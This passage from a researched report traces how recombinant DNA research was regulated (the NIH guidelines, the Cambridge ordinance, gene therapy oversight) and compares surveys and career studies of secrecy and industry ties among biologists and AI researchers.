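| April 1982 | A simpler set of rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

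Fredrickson thought the science required these changes. He writes that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months of publication. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough specialists in infectious disease, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Berg also believed experience had settled the matter, and pointed out in his 2008 *Nature* essay that researchers had since done countless recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to public health.

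The historian Susan Wright puts more weight on interests. Her book *Molecular Politics* (1994) traces how academic scientists and the growing industry pressed for deregulation. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who both took part in the controversy and wrote its history, likewise treated the new consensus on safety as partly a political achievement.

The order of events partly supports the critics. The NIH published its plan for a risk-assessment programme in April 1979, three months after the first relaxation took effect. It already had some evidence, because scientists had reviewed what was known about bacterial hosts at a workshop in June 1977. But by 1973, according to Peterson, scientists were discussing eleven possible hazards, including that bacteria carrying a gene for an animal protein might provoke a person's immune system into attacking normal gut bacteria too. Evidence that K-12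 would not start an epidemic did not settle whether this could happen, a question that mattered most for companies planning to grow hormone-producing bacteria in bulk.

The clearest pressure to relax the guidelines came from academic scientists. In 1981 David Baltimore of MIT and Allan Campbell of Stanford proposed turning them into a voluntary code without penalties. Baltimore had already complained to MIT's provost about local restrictions in 1977, adding, "We need to be cloning now." Companies had less to gain because the guidelines did not bind them, though pharmaceutical firms did discuss the 1978 revision with the NIH. A working group rejected the voluntary code, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory. This outcome suggests that pressure alone did not decide the matter.

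The evidence justified lowering containment more than it justified ending federal monitoring. If K-12 is harmless, scientists can reasonably handle it on an open bench. But the NIH also stopped collecting records that would have helped it notice mistakes, and review had already caught at least one. A researcher had applied to use DNA from a species without mentioning that it made a potent nerve poison, and the committee refused permission only because one member knew the species. Hindsight supports Fredrickson and Berg on how dangerous the research was, but Wright and Krimsky better explain why officials gave up so much oversight before they had finished studying the risks.

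### Cambridge makes the guidelines law

Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research, which Congress had failed to do. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) traces the dispute there to a small classified notice that Harvard placed in a local newspaper in February 1976. The notice announced a public meeting about renovating laboratory space but did not mention recombinant DNA. Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan from the *Boston Phoenix* in June and called hearings. He asked why scientists should do such work in one of the country's most densely populated cities, and what they would pour into the sewers.

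Vellucci's questions turned a research policy issue into a public health issue, and Massachusetts cities had broad powers over public health. Those powers did not depend on who funded an experiment, so Cambridge could regulate a private laboratory as easily as Harvard.

The council extended its moratorium by three months while its board of residents worked. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that in January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The board thought its independence had helped. Scientists might worry that a ban would cost their universities grants and staff, but the residents wrote that this "was never an issue in the deliberations".

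In February the council unanimously made the NIH guidelines law within the city. It also banned work at the highest containment level, P4, and set up a committee to supervise the universities' biosafety committees. According to a library note on the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology*, the universities' committees had to include representatives of laboratory technicians, and workers had to have safety training. The NIH did not require seats for technicians, who would be among the first people exposed in an accident.

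The ordinance dealt with research, and companies tested it within three years. Biogen, which Gilbert and other scientists had founded in 1978, was looking for an American laboratory in 1980. One investor warned that the Cambridge committee would limit the company's activities, but Biogen's American advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Its finance director found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville and found officials in Malden worried. Cambridge had stricter rules, but the city had already fought over them, while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities", he wrote.

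Biogen then discovered that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its own ordinance in 1978. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), an article about Scheffler's research, says that the company reminded the city to restore the rules. Biogen also helped negotiate their extension to large-scale production. Members of the old review board found that many buildings near the site had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. The company agreed to sterilize its waste on the premises and to pay for inspections and health monitoring. It refused to seek a new permit every year, because a denial could have left a plant that had cost millions of dollars idle. In April 1981 the council settled on an annual inspection and passed the revised ordinance by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

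On 4 June 1982, while Biogen was seeking to build a pilot plant in Cambridge, a technician accidentally poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company's president took water samples from nearby sewers and answered pointed questions from city officials. The NIH's scheme was voluntary, so nobody could have penalized the company under it, but Cambridge could have blocked the plant. It did not, and Biogen opened the plant the following year.

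The Genetics Institute, another company with Harvard founders, ran into trouble because there were no rules in place. It planned a laboratory in Somerville, and about 200 residents came to discuss the plan in early 1981. The city had no ordinance and refused a permit, and its aldermen seemed ready to ban the research. The company then tried Boston, where it faced hundreds of residents, months of argument and a newly written ordinance. In 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

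Companies valued settled rules in large part because they needed to finance laboratories. Venture capitalists paid for scientists but disliked paying for construction, and laboratory space could cost four times as much as office space, so companies needed bank loans. Banks wanted assurance that protesters or officials would not close a laboratory they had lent against. Lenders began asking the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had gone through the city's approval process.

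In the 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group, began urging other towns to adopt ordinances modelled on Cambridge's. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules. Scheffler, quoted by MIT, observed that the people asking for these rules had changed from left-wing activists and populist mayors to the industry and property developers.

Scheffler argues from this history that local rules helped the industry to grow. The company documents he cites show convincingly that Biogen preferred strict, settled rules to uncertain ones. They also show that it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT whatever the rules were, so the ordinance may have made Cambridge acceptable to the company without drawing it there. In California, Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation, and Cetus put its recombinant laboratories in Emeryville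 for similar reasons. When Emeryville passed rules anyway, Cetus stayed and hoped that the city would not enforce them. Both regions built large industries, so regulation was compatible with growth but not necessary for it.

The Cambridge residents who reviewed the research in 1976 had nothing to gain from it. By 1982, however, the city was short of tax revenue and wanted companies to fill its empty land. Before one hearing, Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", and assured him that the city wanted the company. The safety conditions remained in force, but the city now had a financial interest in approving the companies it inspected.

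### Gene therapy and the end of case-by-case review

The National Academies report that by the time of a 1985 conference, almost all recombinant DNA experiments were exempt from the guidelines, and participants talked most about how to regulate commercial products. In 1986 the federal government divided that task among the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture, which would use existing laws. The NIH's advisory committee increasingly turned to gene therapy, in which doctors treat patients by putting genes into their cells. It discussed each proposed trial in public before the NIH allowed it to start.

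The FDA had to approve the same trials, and companies and researchers complained of duplication. In July 1996 the NIH proposed to abolish the committee and leave approval to the FDA, which had the legal authority for it. The NIH revised the plan after receiving 71 written comments from patients, companies, scientists and others. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) set out the new version in November, which still left approval to the FDA but kept the committee to discuss trials that raised new questions. The NIH put this into effect in 1997. Jesse Gelsinger's death in a 1999 trial drew new attention to the field, but the committee could still only advise.

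In April 2019 the NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials and stopped requiring researchers to register trials with the agency. It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and gave it the broader job of advising on emerging biotechnologies. The FDA now decides whether a trial may go ahead, and biosafety committees at the institutions involved check the handling of the material.

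This closed the old gap for gene therapy, because the FDA's review is legally binding whether or not a company takes federal money. But the FDA keeps most of what companies submit confidential, whereas the advisory committee had debated trial plans in open meetings. Other scientists and the public therefore lost a regular chance to question a trial before it began.

### What remains of the 1976 system

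The guidelines still sort experiments into four levels of containment, now called biosafety levels, and institutional biosafety committees still apply them. They still bind institutions that receive NIH funding. Companies without NIH funding could follow them under a section on voluntary compliance that the NIH (1994) kept in its rules long after the first scheme, and many do so because a local law or a business partner requires it. The committee that the Cambridge council created in 1977 continues as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, according to Cambridge Day.

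In May 2025 a presidential order on dangerous biological research told officials to draw up a strategy for work done without federal funding, and to propose legislation wherever the government lacked the power to control such work. From June the NIH required institutions under the guidelines to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings, which outsiders previously had to request.

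## What scientists say in surveys about secrecy and industry ties

Court files exposed the secrecy of one group at UCSF, and surveys give a rough estimate of how common secrecy was among other scientists. Between 1984 and 2013, a group based mainly at Harvard, including David Blumenthal, Eric Campbell and Darren Zinner, repeatedly surveyed American life scientists about industry money and data withholding. Data withholding means refusing to share results, data or materials with other researchers, or delaying their publication.

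### Companies and faculty, 1984 to 1995

Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues began by surveying 106 biotechnology companies in 1984. *Industrial support of university research in biotechnology* (1986) reports that nearly half of them funded university research, and estimates that industry might fund as much as a quarter of all university work in the field. A dollar the companies spent at a university produced more patent applications than a dollar spent on their other research. The group thought that small firms might pose a greater risk to openness than large ones.

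In 1985 Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 universities. *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (1986) reported that biotechnology researchers with industry support published more, patented more and earned more than colleagues without it. They were also much more likely to say that their research had led to trade secrets and that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects. The team also surveyed 693 doctoral students and other advanced trainees that year. Among those whose advisers had industry support, 34% felt constrained in discussing their results with other scientists, according to *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, a 2005 review by members of the team in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

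Blumenthal, Campbell and Causino ran a larger faculty survey between October 1994 and April 1995 at the 50 universities with the most NIH funding. Of 3,169 eligible life scientists, 2,052 replied (65%), and 28% of those had research support from industry. The table combines their results with further figures from the 2005 review.

| Mid-1990s survey | With industry support | Without |
|---|---|---|
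| Work had resulted in trade secrets | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| Considered commercial prospects when choosing topics | 35% | 14% |
| Peer-reviewed articles in three years | 14.6 | 10.1 |
| Had applied for a patent | 42% | 24% |
| Had a product on the market | 26.1% | 10.8% |
| Had a start-up company | 14.3% | 6.0% |

Industry-funded scientists were thus about three times as likely to report trade secrets, but most of them reported none. Scientists without industry money made up nearly half of those who reported trade secrets, because they were far more numerous. Although industry-funded scientists published more overall, those who got more than two thirds of their research money from industry published less than those who got a smaller share. Their articles also had less influence on other researchers' work than articles by scientists with no industry money.

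In 1997 Blumenthal's team published an analysis of withholding based on the same survey. It found that 19.8% of respondents had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the three years before the survey. They did so to apply for a patent or negotiate over one, to protect their scientific lead, to settle who owned the intellectual property, or to slow the spread of results they did not want known. The last reason matters most for safety, because an unwelcome result may be evidence of harm, as it was in some drug studies that companies suppressed.

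A six-month delay is longer than companies usually asked for. The 2005 review reports that sponsors commonly demanded 30 to 90 days to look at results before a scientist submitted them. Universities did little to stop longer delays. Of the 100 universities with the most NIH funding in 1998, only 12% had conflict-of-interest policies that limited how long a scientist could delay publication.

Companies also influenced scientists through gifts. In the mid-1990s, 43% of the faculty had received a research gift, most often biological materials such as cell lines. Some gifts came with harmless conditions, such as a request for an acknowledgement, but *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that about a third of recipients reported more troubling conditions.

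### Geneticists and trainees, 2000 to 2003

The team gave extra weight to genetics in its next survey, in 2000, because it was the part of biology closest to the market. About 64% of the eligible scientists replied. *Codifying Collegiality* (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, 2014) reports that 44% of the geneticists had withheld data in some form in the previous three years, compared with 32% of other life scientists.

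Scientists reported far more refusals by others than by themselves. Among geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published finding, 47% had met at least one refusal, but only 12% of geneticists admitted refusing such a request (Harvard Gazette, 2002). Both figures can be accurate, because someone who makes many requests needs only one refusal to be counted, and a single sought-after laboratory can turn away dozens of people. But the 12% is likely to be too low, since a scientist who leaves an email unanswered may not count that as a refusal, while the person waiting for a reply probably does.

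*Sharing in Science* (American Scientist, 2002), written by researchers who worked on the survey, looks at the geneticists' motives for withholding results. About 30% had withheld results from other academics before publication. Of these, 75% called protecting their students' ability to publish "very important", and 67% said the same about their own ability to publish. Only 21% said this about agreements with industry sponsors. Of the geneticists surveyed, 91% agreed at least somewhat that scientists should share results freely with all their peers, but 51% agreed that they should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority.

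Financial ties to industry made geneticists modestly more likely to withhold information. At professional conferences, 12% of those with no industry relationship usually or always held back unpublished information, compared with 15% of those whose only tie was industry support for their work and 19% of those who stood to gain personally, for example as consultants or company owners. The article concludes that commerce is only a small part of why scientists are reluctant to share, and that the effort of sharing, the fear that a rival will publish first and distrust matter more.

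That conclusion fits everyday reticence better than it fits long publication delays. In their 2005 review, the team reported that scientists with industry funding were significantly more likely to delay publication by more than six months to allow commercialization of the results. Worry about a rival gives a geneticist reason to publish quickly, while a pending patent may require waiting.

*Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences at 50 universities. Some 23% had asked for material connected with published research and been refused, and 7.9% had refused someone else's request. About half said that withholding had slowed their own research, and a third that it had harmed their education. The survey also included trainees in computer science and chemical engineering, which allows a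 rare direct comparison with computing. The researchers concluded that withholding was a more serious problem in the life sciences, so computer science seems to have been the more open field for trainees in 2003.

### Did industry money cause the secrecy?

None of these surveys can establish that industry ties make scientists more secretive. Companies look for scientists with valuable results, who have more to protect and more rivals to fear whoever pays them. In the 2000 survey, 40% of geneticists with a personal financial stake said that a competitor had beaten them to publication after they shared results, against 28% of those with no industry ties, which may be a sign of this selection. The same selection may explain the favourable findings. According to Brandeis University's *Heller's Darren Zinner*, Zinner thought it more likely that companies sought out productive scientists than that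 their money made scientists productive.

Zinner was discussing the team's next faculty survey. The team mailed it in late 2006 and early 2007, and 74% of more than 2,900 eligible scientists answered. The share of faculty receiving research money from industry had fallen from 28% in 1995 to 20%. Over the same period, the NIH's budget had doubled and many universities had tightened their conflict-of-interest rules. About 53% of respondents still had some tie to a company, most often through consulting, paid talks, research grants or seats on advisory boards.

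Among researchers with no corporate sponsor, the rates of both patenting and trade secrecy had more than doubled since 1985, which suggests that sponsors were not the main cause of secrecy. Universities probably contributed much to the increase, because the Bayh-Dole Act had given them reason to encourage patents. A biologist could thus come under commercial pressure without dealing with a company. Comparing industry-funded scientists with others may understate the effect of commercialization, since it had changed both groups.

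Public funding also puts pressure on scientists. *Institutions' expectations for researchers' self-funding, federal grant holding, and private industry involvement* (2009) reports on another survey, sent in 2006 and 2007 to 5,000 biomedical and social scientists at 50 leading American universities, many of whom had to raise their own research funds. Scientists were more likely to admit to at least one of ten serious kinds of misbehaviour if their universities expected them to win outside grants or if they held federal grants. For example, 9.6% of federally funded researchers said they had reviewed other people's papers or proposals carelessly or inappropriately, compared with 3.9% of those without federal funding.

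Among researchers with industry ties, 28.5% reported committing at least one serious misbehaviour and 12.2% reported outright misconduct, compared with 21.5% and 7.1% of those without ties. Because misbehaviour was also common among researchers without ties, it is hard to treat public funding as a baseline free of it. Competition for funds of any kind seems to weaken researchers' norms. A commercial stake may weaken them further, or may simply be more common among ambitious people. Economists have since used patents and changes in the law to separate these explanations.

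Self-reporting also probably makes the totals too low, because scientists know they are supposed to share and some will conceal that they don't. It could bias comparisons between scientists with and without industry ties in either direction. A contract with a sponsor may define what is confidential, which makes a trade secret easy to remember and report, while a scientist with no contract may withhold the same sort of result and never call it a secret. The most secretive scientists may also not have responded. Nearly all these surveys went to universities, so they left out biologists who had already moved to companies.

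### What recovered by 2013

After 2000, journals increasingly required authors to post data and methods online, and public repositories grew. From 2003 the NIH asked applicants for grants above $500,000 a year to submit a plan for sharing their data. In 2013 Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed life scientists again, using the same sampling method and many of the same questions as in 2000. This time only 1,165 of 2,853 replied (41%).

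About 65% of respondents said that the policies of their funder, the NIH, had encouraged sharing, but only 35% said so of journals' rules. A quarter said that their universities' technology-transfer policies, which cover the commercial use of research, had discouraged sharing. Most scientists said they obeyed the new requirements. Of those who had to deposit data from studies that scan whole genomes for links to disease, 96% said they had done so.

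Yet scientists had not become measurably more willing to help one another. The proportion who had refused at least one colleague's request in the previous three years was statistically no different from 2000, and neither was the proportion who had been refused. But much of the sharing had moved to repositories, where a rival could not refuse a request. Over three years, the average scientist in 2013 received 10.8 requests from colleagues, down from 19.4, and made 6.6, down from 8.4, but also made 8.4 requests to repositories.

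Access did recover while universities were still patenting. The NIH succeeded partly because its sharing rules applied to everyone it funded. Scientists who share risk losing their lead to rivals who don't, but that risk shrinks when all of them must share. The agency's safety guidelines had also relied on its control over funding.

One drawback was that scientists in 2013 were less likely to say that sharing had led to new research or collaborations, probably because people can download a file without talking to the person who made it. The rules also had weak support among the people who had to apply them. Of respondents who had reviewed grant proposals, 30% gave no weight to the data-sharing plans. Only 4% of respondents had ever complained to a funder, journal or professional association about someone who would not share. The survey did not test whether the deposited data were good enough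 to use.

Some scientists still treated sharing as normal and broke rules that restricted it. To protect their property rights, universities usually require a contract before a scientist sends materials to another laboratory. Nearly a quarter of respondents sometimes or always ignored this requirement. Most of them blamed the time and paperwork, but 48% also said that objecting to such restrictions in principle was a moderately or very important reason.

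### How one scientist can be both open and secretive

Interviews can explain why scientists behave in the ways that questionnaires record. *"Open science" meets commercial realities* (McLennan and Maslen, 2025) draws on interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 15 Australian scientists and seven commercialization and legal professionals. The scientists worked in synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, where some leading institutions have promoted free sharing of basic tools since the early 2000s.

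These scientists were generous with published work. One said that authors usually answered questions by email and passed on details missing from their papers. But they shared selectively, and what they held back depended more on the project than on their employer. A university biologist might give away a basic tool but say nothing about a project with a commercial partner. McLennan and Maslen describe this as knowing which "hat" one is wearing. This is difficult because a scientist has to guess early whether a finding will be commercially valuable, and talking about it too soon can make it unpatentable.

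If American geneticists are also more secretive about some projects than others, this would help explain why the 2000 survey, which compared people rather than projects, found such small differences between those with industry ties and those without. Twenty-two interviews, some arranged through earlier participants, cannot show how common the pattern is. Some of the withholding described in them had little to do with money. A university researcher complained that scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so others waste time repeating them.

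### What AI researchers have been asked

No survey of AI researchers from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover whether they have withheld results, for how long, and why, as the surveys of biologists did. The existing studies of AI researchers mostly concern opinions and forecasts.

The largest of these surveys, from University College London, asked AI researchers about the risks and benefits of AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses collected in 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. When respondents named the one thing that worried them most, 10.6% chose malicious use and 3.9% chose the concentration of power in a few hands. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of the respondents in industry thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, and that academics were more inclined to require the creator's permission.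 The industry researchers' view suits their employers, but people who already held it may also have been more willing to join a company.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, seven of whom worked at frontier AI companies and four of whom had done so before. They asked whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. To explain why companies would keep models internal, 12 interviewees mentioned protecting a company's lead, ten the shortage of computing power, and six security or the spread of dangerous capabilities. These are predictions about products, but they suggest that researchers who know the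 companies expect commercial motives for secrecy to be stronger than safety motives.

Several company researchers also said their leaders encouraged frank discussion of the risks of self-improving AI. One of them thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. Such discussion is valuable, but outsiders can't check results that are only discussed inside the company.

Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency about AI development. Such statements may not reflect what people do, since many of the geneticists who endorsed free sharing in the biology surveys had recently withheld results themselves. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences. A strong majority thought that institutions should review research for potential harm before publication, but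 this too is an opinion rather than a report of what happened to their own papers. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) found 85 to 90% support for partly or fully open policies, but those policies concern making referees' reports public.

Most of what is known about employers' control over publication comes from former employees. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become "hard for me to publish" on all the topics he cared about, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. His account is first-hand, but it can't show how many of his former colleagues would agree.

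### What a comparable survey of AI researchers would need to ask

To match the biology surveys, researchers would have to ask about specific events within a fixed period, such as the past three years:

1. Has anyone delayed one of your papers by more than six months, made you remove results from it or stopped it altogether? Who decided?
2. What were the reasons? Respondents should be able to rate competition, patents, legal risk, embarrassment to the employer and danger of misuse separately, because companies often cite safety and competition together.
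3. Have you refused another researcher's request for code, data or a model's weights, and has anyone refused yours?
4. Have you found a hazard that your employer did not let you report outside the company? Whom did you tell?
5. Who pays your salary and research costs, do you own shares in an AI company, and has one given you free computing power?

The last question should ask for facts rather than for the respondent's opinion of how industry ties influenced them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) speculates that researchers often regard their industry ties as irrelevant to their choices. A researcher who thinks so would honestly answer that the ties had no effect.

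Choosing whom to survey about secrecy would be harder in AI than it was in biology. The University College London team invited people who had posted papers on a preprint server, and Zhang and colleagues chose conference authors. Both methods miss researchers whose employers don't let them publish anything, and those researchers matter most to a survey of secrecy. A better sample would start from employment records and include former staff.

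A survey of frontier AI company employees would also need to protect anonymity more carefully. In 2013 the biologists mailed back an unmarked questionnaire and a separate postcard confirming they had done so, which let the survey company send reminders without knowing who gave which answers. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, an employer's name and a job title could identify someone, so the survey would have to use broad categories. Some employees might still not answer because of confidentiality agreements.

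## Researchers who moved to companies: what career records show

Economists can use career records to track scientists who left universities for companies, whom the surveys missed. They build these records from the employers that authors list on their papers, or by matching authors to payroll data and online profiles. The records suggest that leading biologists mostly kept their university posts when they took on company roles, while many AI researchers gave theirs up.

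### Star biologists with two posts

In 1988 Lynne Zucker and Marilynn Brewer began studying elite scientists and the founding of biotechnology firms from the University of California, Los Angeles. Michael Darby joined in 1992. *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* (Zucker and Darby, 1998) defines a "star" as a scientist who, by 1990, had more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries, or at least 20 articles reporting such discoveries, recorded in GenBank, a public databank of DNA sequences. Worldwide, 327 people qualified.

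The team collected the stars' articles by hand and recorded where each author worked. A star who published with a company's employees, or as one of them, counted as tied to that company, and the number of such articles measured the star's involvement. This is a good measure of shared laboratory work, but it misses professors who advised a firm or owned part of it but never wrote a paper with its staff.

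According to Zucker, Darby and Armstrong's *Commercializing Knowledge* (2002), most scientists with ties to firms "wear two hats" as university professors and as leaders or laboratory heads at a firm. The evidence for "most" comes from interviews at universities and firms on both American coasts, not from a published count. *Labor Mobility from Academe to Commerce* (Zucker, Darby and Torero, 1997) separated star scientists who worked part-time with a firm from those employed full-time, and the paper's 2002 version confirms that full-time moves were rarer.

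Professors were prominent in the most successful companies. Of the ten most highly valued biotechnology firms in 1994, four had named at least one star in their IPO prospectus, and seven had published papers with one. Phillip Sharp of MIT sat on Biogen's scientific board, and Boyer was a vice president and director of Genentech.

National rules affected how common these arrangements were. Professors at Japan's national universities could not start firms on the side, so companies sent employees to work in the professors' laboratories instead. Europe had many stars, but fewer than a tenth of the stars who had published with or for a firm were there. Zucker and Darby connect this with Europe's reliance on research institutes rather than universities.

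Zucker and Darby found that star scientists published more articles while they were tied to firms than before or afterwards, though they had expected stars who went into business to be a loss to science. In the United States, other scientists also cited those articles more often. Because the study compares each scientist with his or her own record, differences in talent between scientists cannot explain the result. But firms may have approached scientists just as those scientists were entering a productive period.

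The same studies suggest that star scientists did not share their knowledge freely. Companies near a star's university did better only if they had written papers with the stars. If professors had been giving their knowledge away in seminars, neighbouring firms without such ties should have gained too. Zucker and Darby think that new techniques were hard to learn without working beside the discoverer, but their interviews also suggested that the stars knew what their discoveries were worth and used this to their advantage.

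The definition of a star also leaves out some careers. A biologist who joined a company in 1980 and stopped publishing would probably never have reported enough sequences to qualify. The studies therefore provide much less evidence about scientists who left universities for good than about those who managed careers in both universities and companies.

### AI researchers who left universities

In 2013 Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold a start-up to Google and went to work there with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, treat the sale as an early sign of a wider movement. They matched people who had written AI papers to US payroll records and followed 42,000 of them. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means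 any employer other than a university, college or similar school, so it includes nonprofits.

The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s, and about 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the following five years. Pay was an obvious attraction. In 2021 the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities.

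Many researchers now skip the academic career. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used online professional profiles to track 150,000 people who had published computer science papers. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 61% were working in academia three years later, compared with 47% of those who finished in 2020. The share working at six big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%. The shift seems to have gone further in AI. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that 70% of new AI PhDs went straight into industry.

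All these figures are now out of date. The payroll data end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the six companies include Google DeepMind's parent company but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The growth of the frontier AI companies since then has probably moved the figures further in the same direction, but no career study has yet measured by how much.

Companies have hired the AI researchers universities would most like to keep. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found a growing net flow of researchers from elite universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Its model estimated that a researcher about five years into a career and among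 the most cited was 100 times as likely to move in the next year as one with ten years' experience and average citations.

Open publication helps companies recruit. Miserocchi and colleagues studied a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. They compared first-time authors whose papers had similar scores but different outcomes. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six companies by roughly two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. Companies thus find talent through a system of open papers and public refereeing to which their own employees contribute less.

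In the late 2010s, a University of Rochester count found that 153 AI professors had left American and Canadian universities for commercial jobs over 15 years, according to Rise Networks. Miserocchi and colleagues report that the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that students founded fewer start-ups after such departures. Industry hiring may therefore have slowed one route to commercialization and left the companies that hired the professors with fewer new competitors. Professors also train the people who could later check companies' work, but nobody seems to have measured whether departures reduced the number of such people.

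### What movers published afterwards

The main results on research output point in different directions for the two fields:

| Study | Who moved | Compared with | Published work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zucker and Darby | Star biologists with ties to firms | The same stars before and after the ties | More articles during the ties; in the US, more citations too |
| Akcigit and colleagues | US AI researchers who left universities | Academics who changed universities | 64% fewer papers after three years |
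| Miserocchi and colleagues | Computer scientists who joined the six companies | Those who took tenure-track posts | 57% fewer papers after five years; 46% fewer in AI |
| Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) | AI researchers who left universities | Researchers with less time in industry | Less cited, less novel and less disruptive |

The studies followed different kinds of people, which explains some of the contrast. The biologists were a tiny elite who could bargain with both employers, while the AI studies cover tens of thousands of people, many of them just out of graduate school. A fairer comparison would include ordinary biologists who took full-time company jobs.

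The drop in AI papers is still hard to dismiss, because two teams found similar declines using different records and comparison groups. Akcigit and colleagues reduced one obvious bias by comparing leavers only with other people who had changed jobs, and the two groups had similar publication trends beforehand. Miserocchi and colleagues are less sure of their figure, because the people who joined the six companies had been publishing at a fast-rising rate. If they were producing extra papers to get hired, some decline would have followed anyway. With that caveat, the team estimates that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record.

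Researchers who moved to companies kept inventing. Akcigit and colleagues found that they obtained 530% more patents a year than academics who changed universities, after accounting for the gap between the two groups before the move. Patents make some of this knowledge public, but they do little to help outsiders check how a company's AI model behaves.

Evidence on the quality of the remaining papers is less consistent. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies, summarizes an analysis by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 1.7 million papers by 143,000 AI researchers from 2000 to 2021. The more time researchers spent in industry, the less disruptive, novel and cited their papers were. A disruptive paper makes earlier approaches obsolete, so later authors tend to cite it without citing its predecessors. Most of the other studies in the inventory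 found that disruptiveness fell regardless of who employed the researchers, so employers may not be responsible for all of the decline.

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* that papers by all-industry teams were more disruptive than those by all-academic teams, and about 74% more likely to be among the most cited. Academic teams' papers drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work. These results can fit with those of Jurowetzki and colleagues, who followed individuals over time instead of comparing teams. If companies hire the most cited researchers, their teams can have more influence than academic teams even as each recruit's published work becomes less influential. Both studies found that industry papers are less novel.

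Neither study can distinguish a researcher who has fewer new ideas from one whose employer keeps the best ideas private. Databases of papers record only what companies release, and a researcher who stops publishing drops out of them. Payroll records show where people work whether or not they publish, but they omit anyone who has never written a paper, including engineers hired before they could publish.

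### Whom a researcher answers to

A biologist with posts at both a university and a company could still be disciplined by the university, and a public funder usually set conditions on his laboratory. The NIH's safety guidelines applied to his academic experiments even if he owned shares in the company. If he fell out with the company, he still had a salary, a laboratory and students. An AI researcher who resigns from a university to join a company gives up this outside oversight and the academic job to fall back on. The employer decides what the researcher may publish, which models the researcher can study and which safety rules apply, and often pays partly in shares.

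Universities had only limited control over their biologists. Goodman and Rutter both held university posts when they concealed the insulin clones. Holding posts at both a university and a company creates a conflict of interest inside the university and gives a scientist two places to keep secrets. But it also gives someone outside the company a right to ask questions, as UCSF's biosafety committee eventually did. Once a biologist moved to the company's own laboratory, the university and the NIH lost most of that right.

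Dual posts exist in AI too. Yann LeCun became the first director of Meta's AI laboratory while keeping a connection with New York University, and Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud. Akcigit and colleagues found that the proportion of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true figures are higher, because payroll records leave out most consulting. In AI, unlike in molecular biology, a dual post is one option among several, and young researchers usually choose another. A university appointment also gives an outsider less control over frontier research when the company owns the computers and models.

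Researchers who stay in universities may still adopt companies' habits. Houssard compared how academic and industrial teams handled papers and the computer code behind them. Purely academic teams still had their own practices, but teams that included both academics and industry researchers leaned towards industry's practices and were more successful.

### Where AI safety researchers work

None of these career studies identifies safety researchers separately. No public census appears to show how many work at frontier AI companies, where they trained, or where they go when they leave. Job titles don't clearly identify them, because the same person may work on making a model both safer and more useful. A reliable count would need companies' staff lists with each person's previous and next employer.

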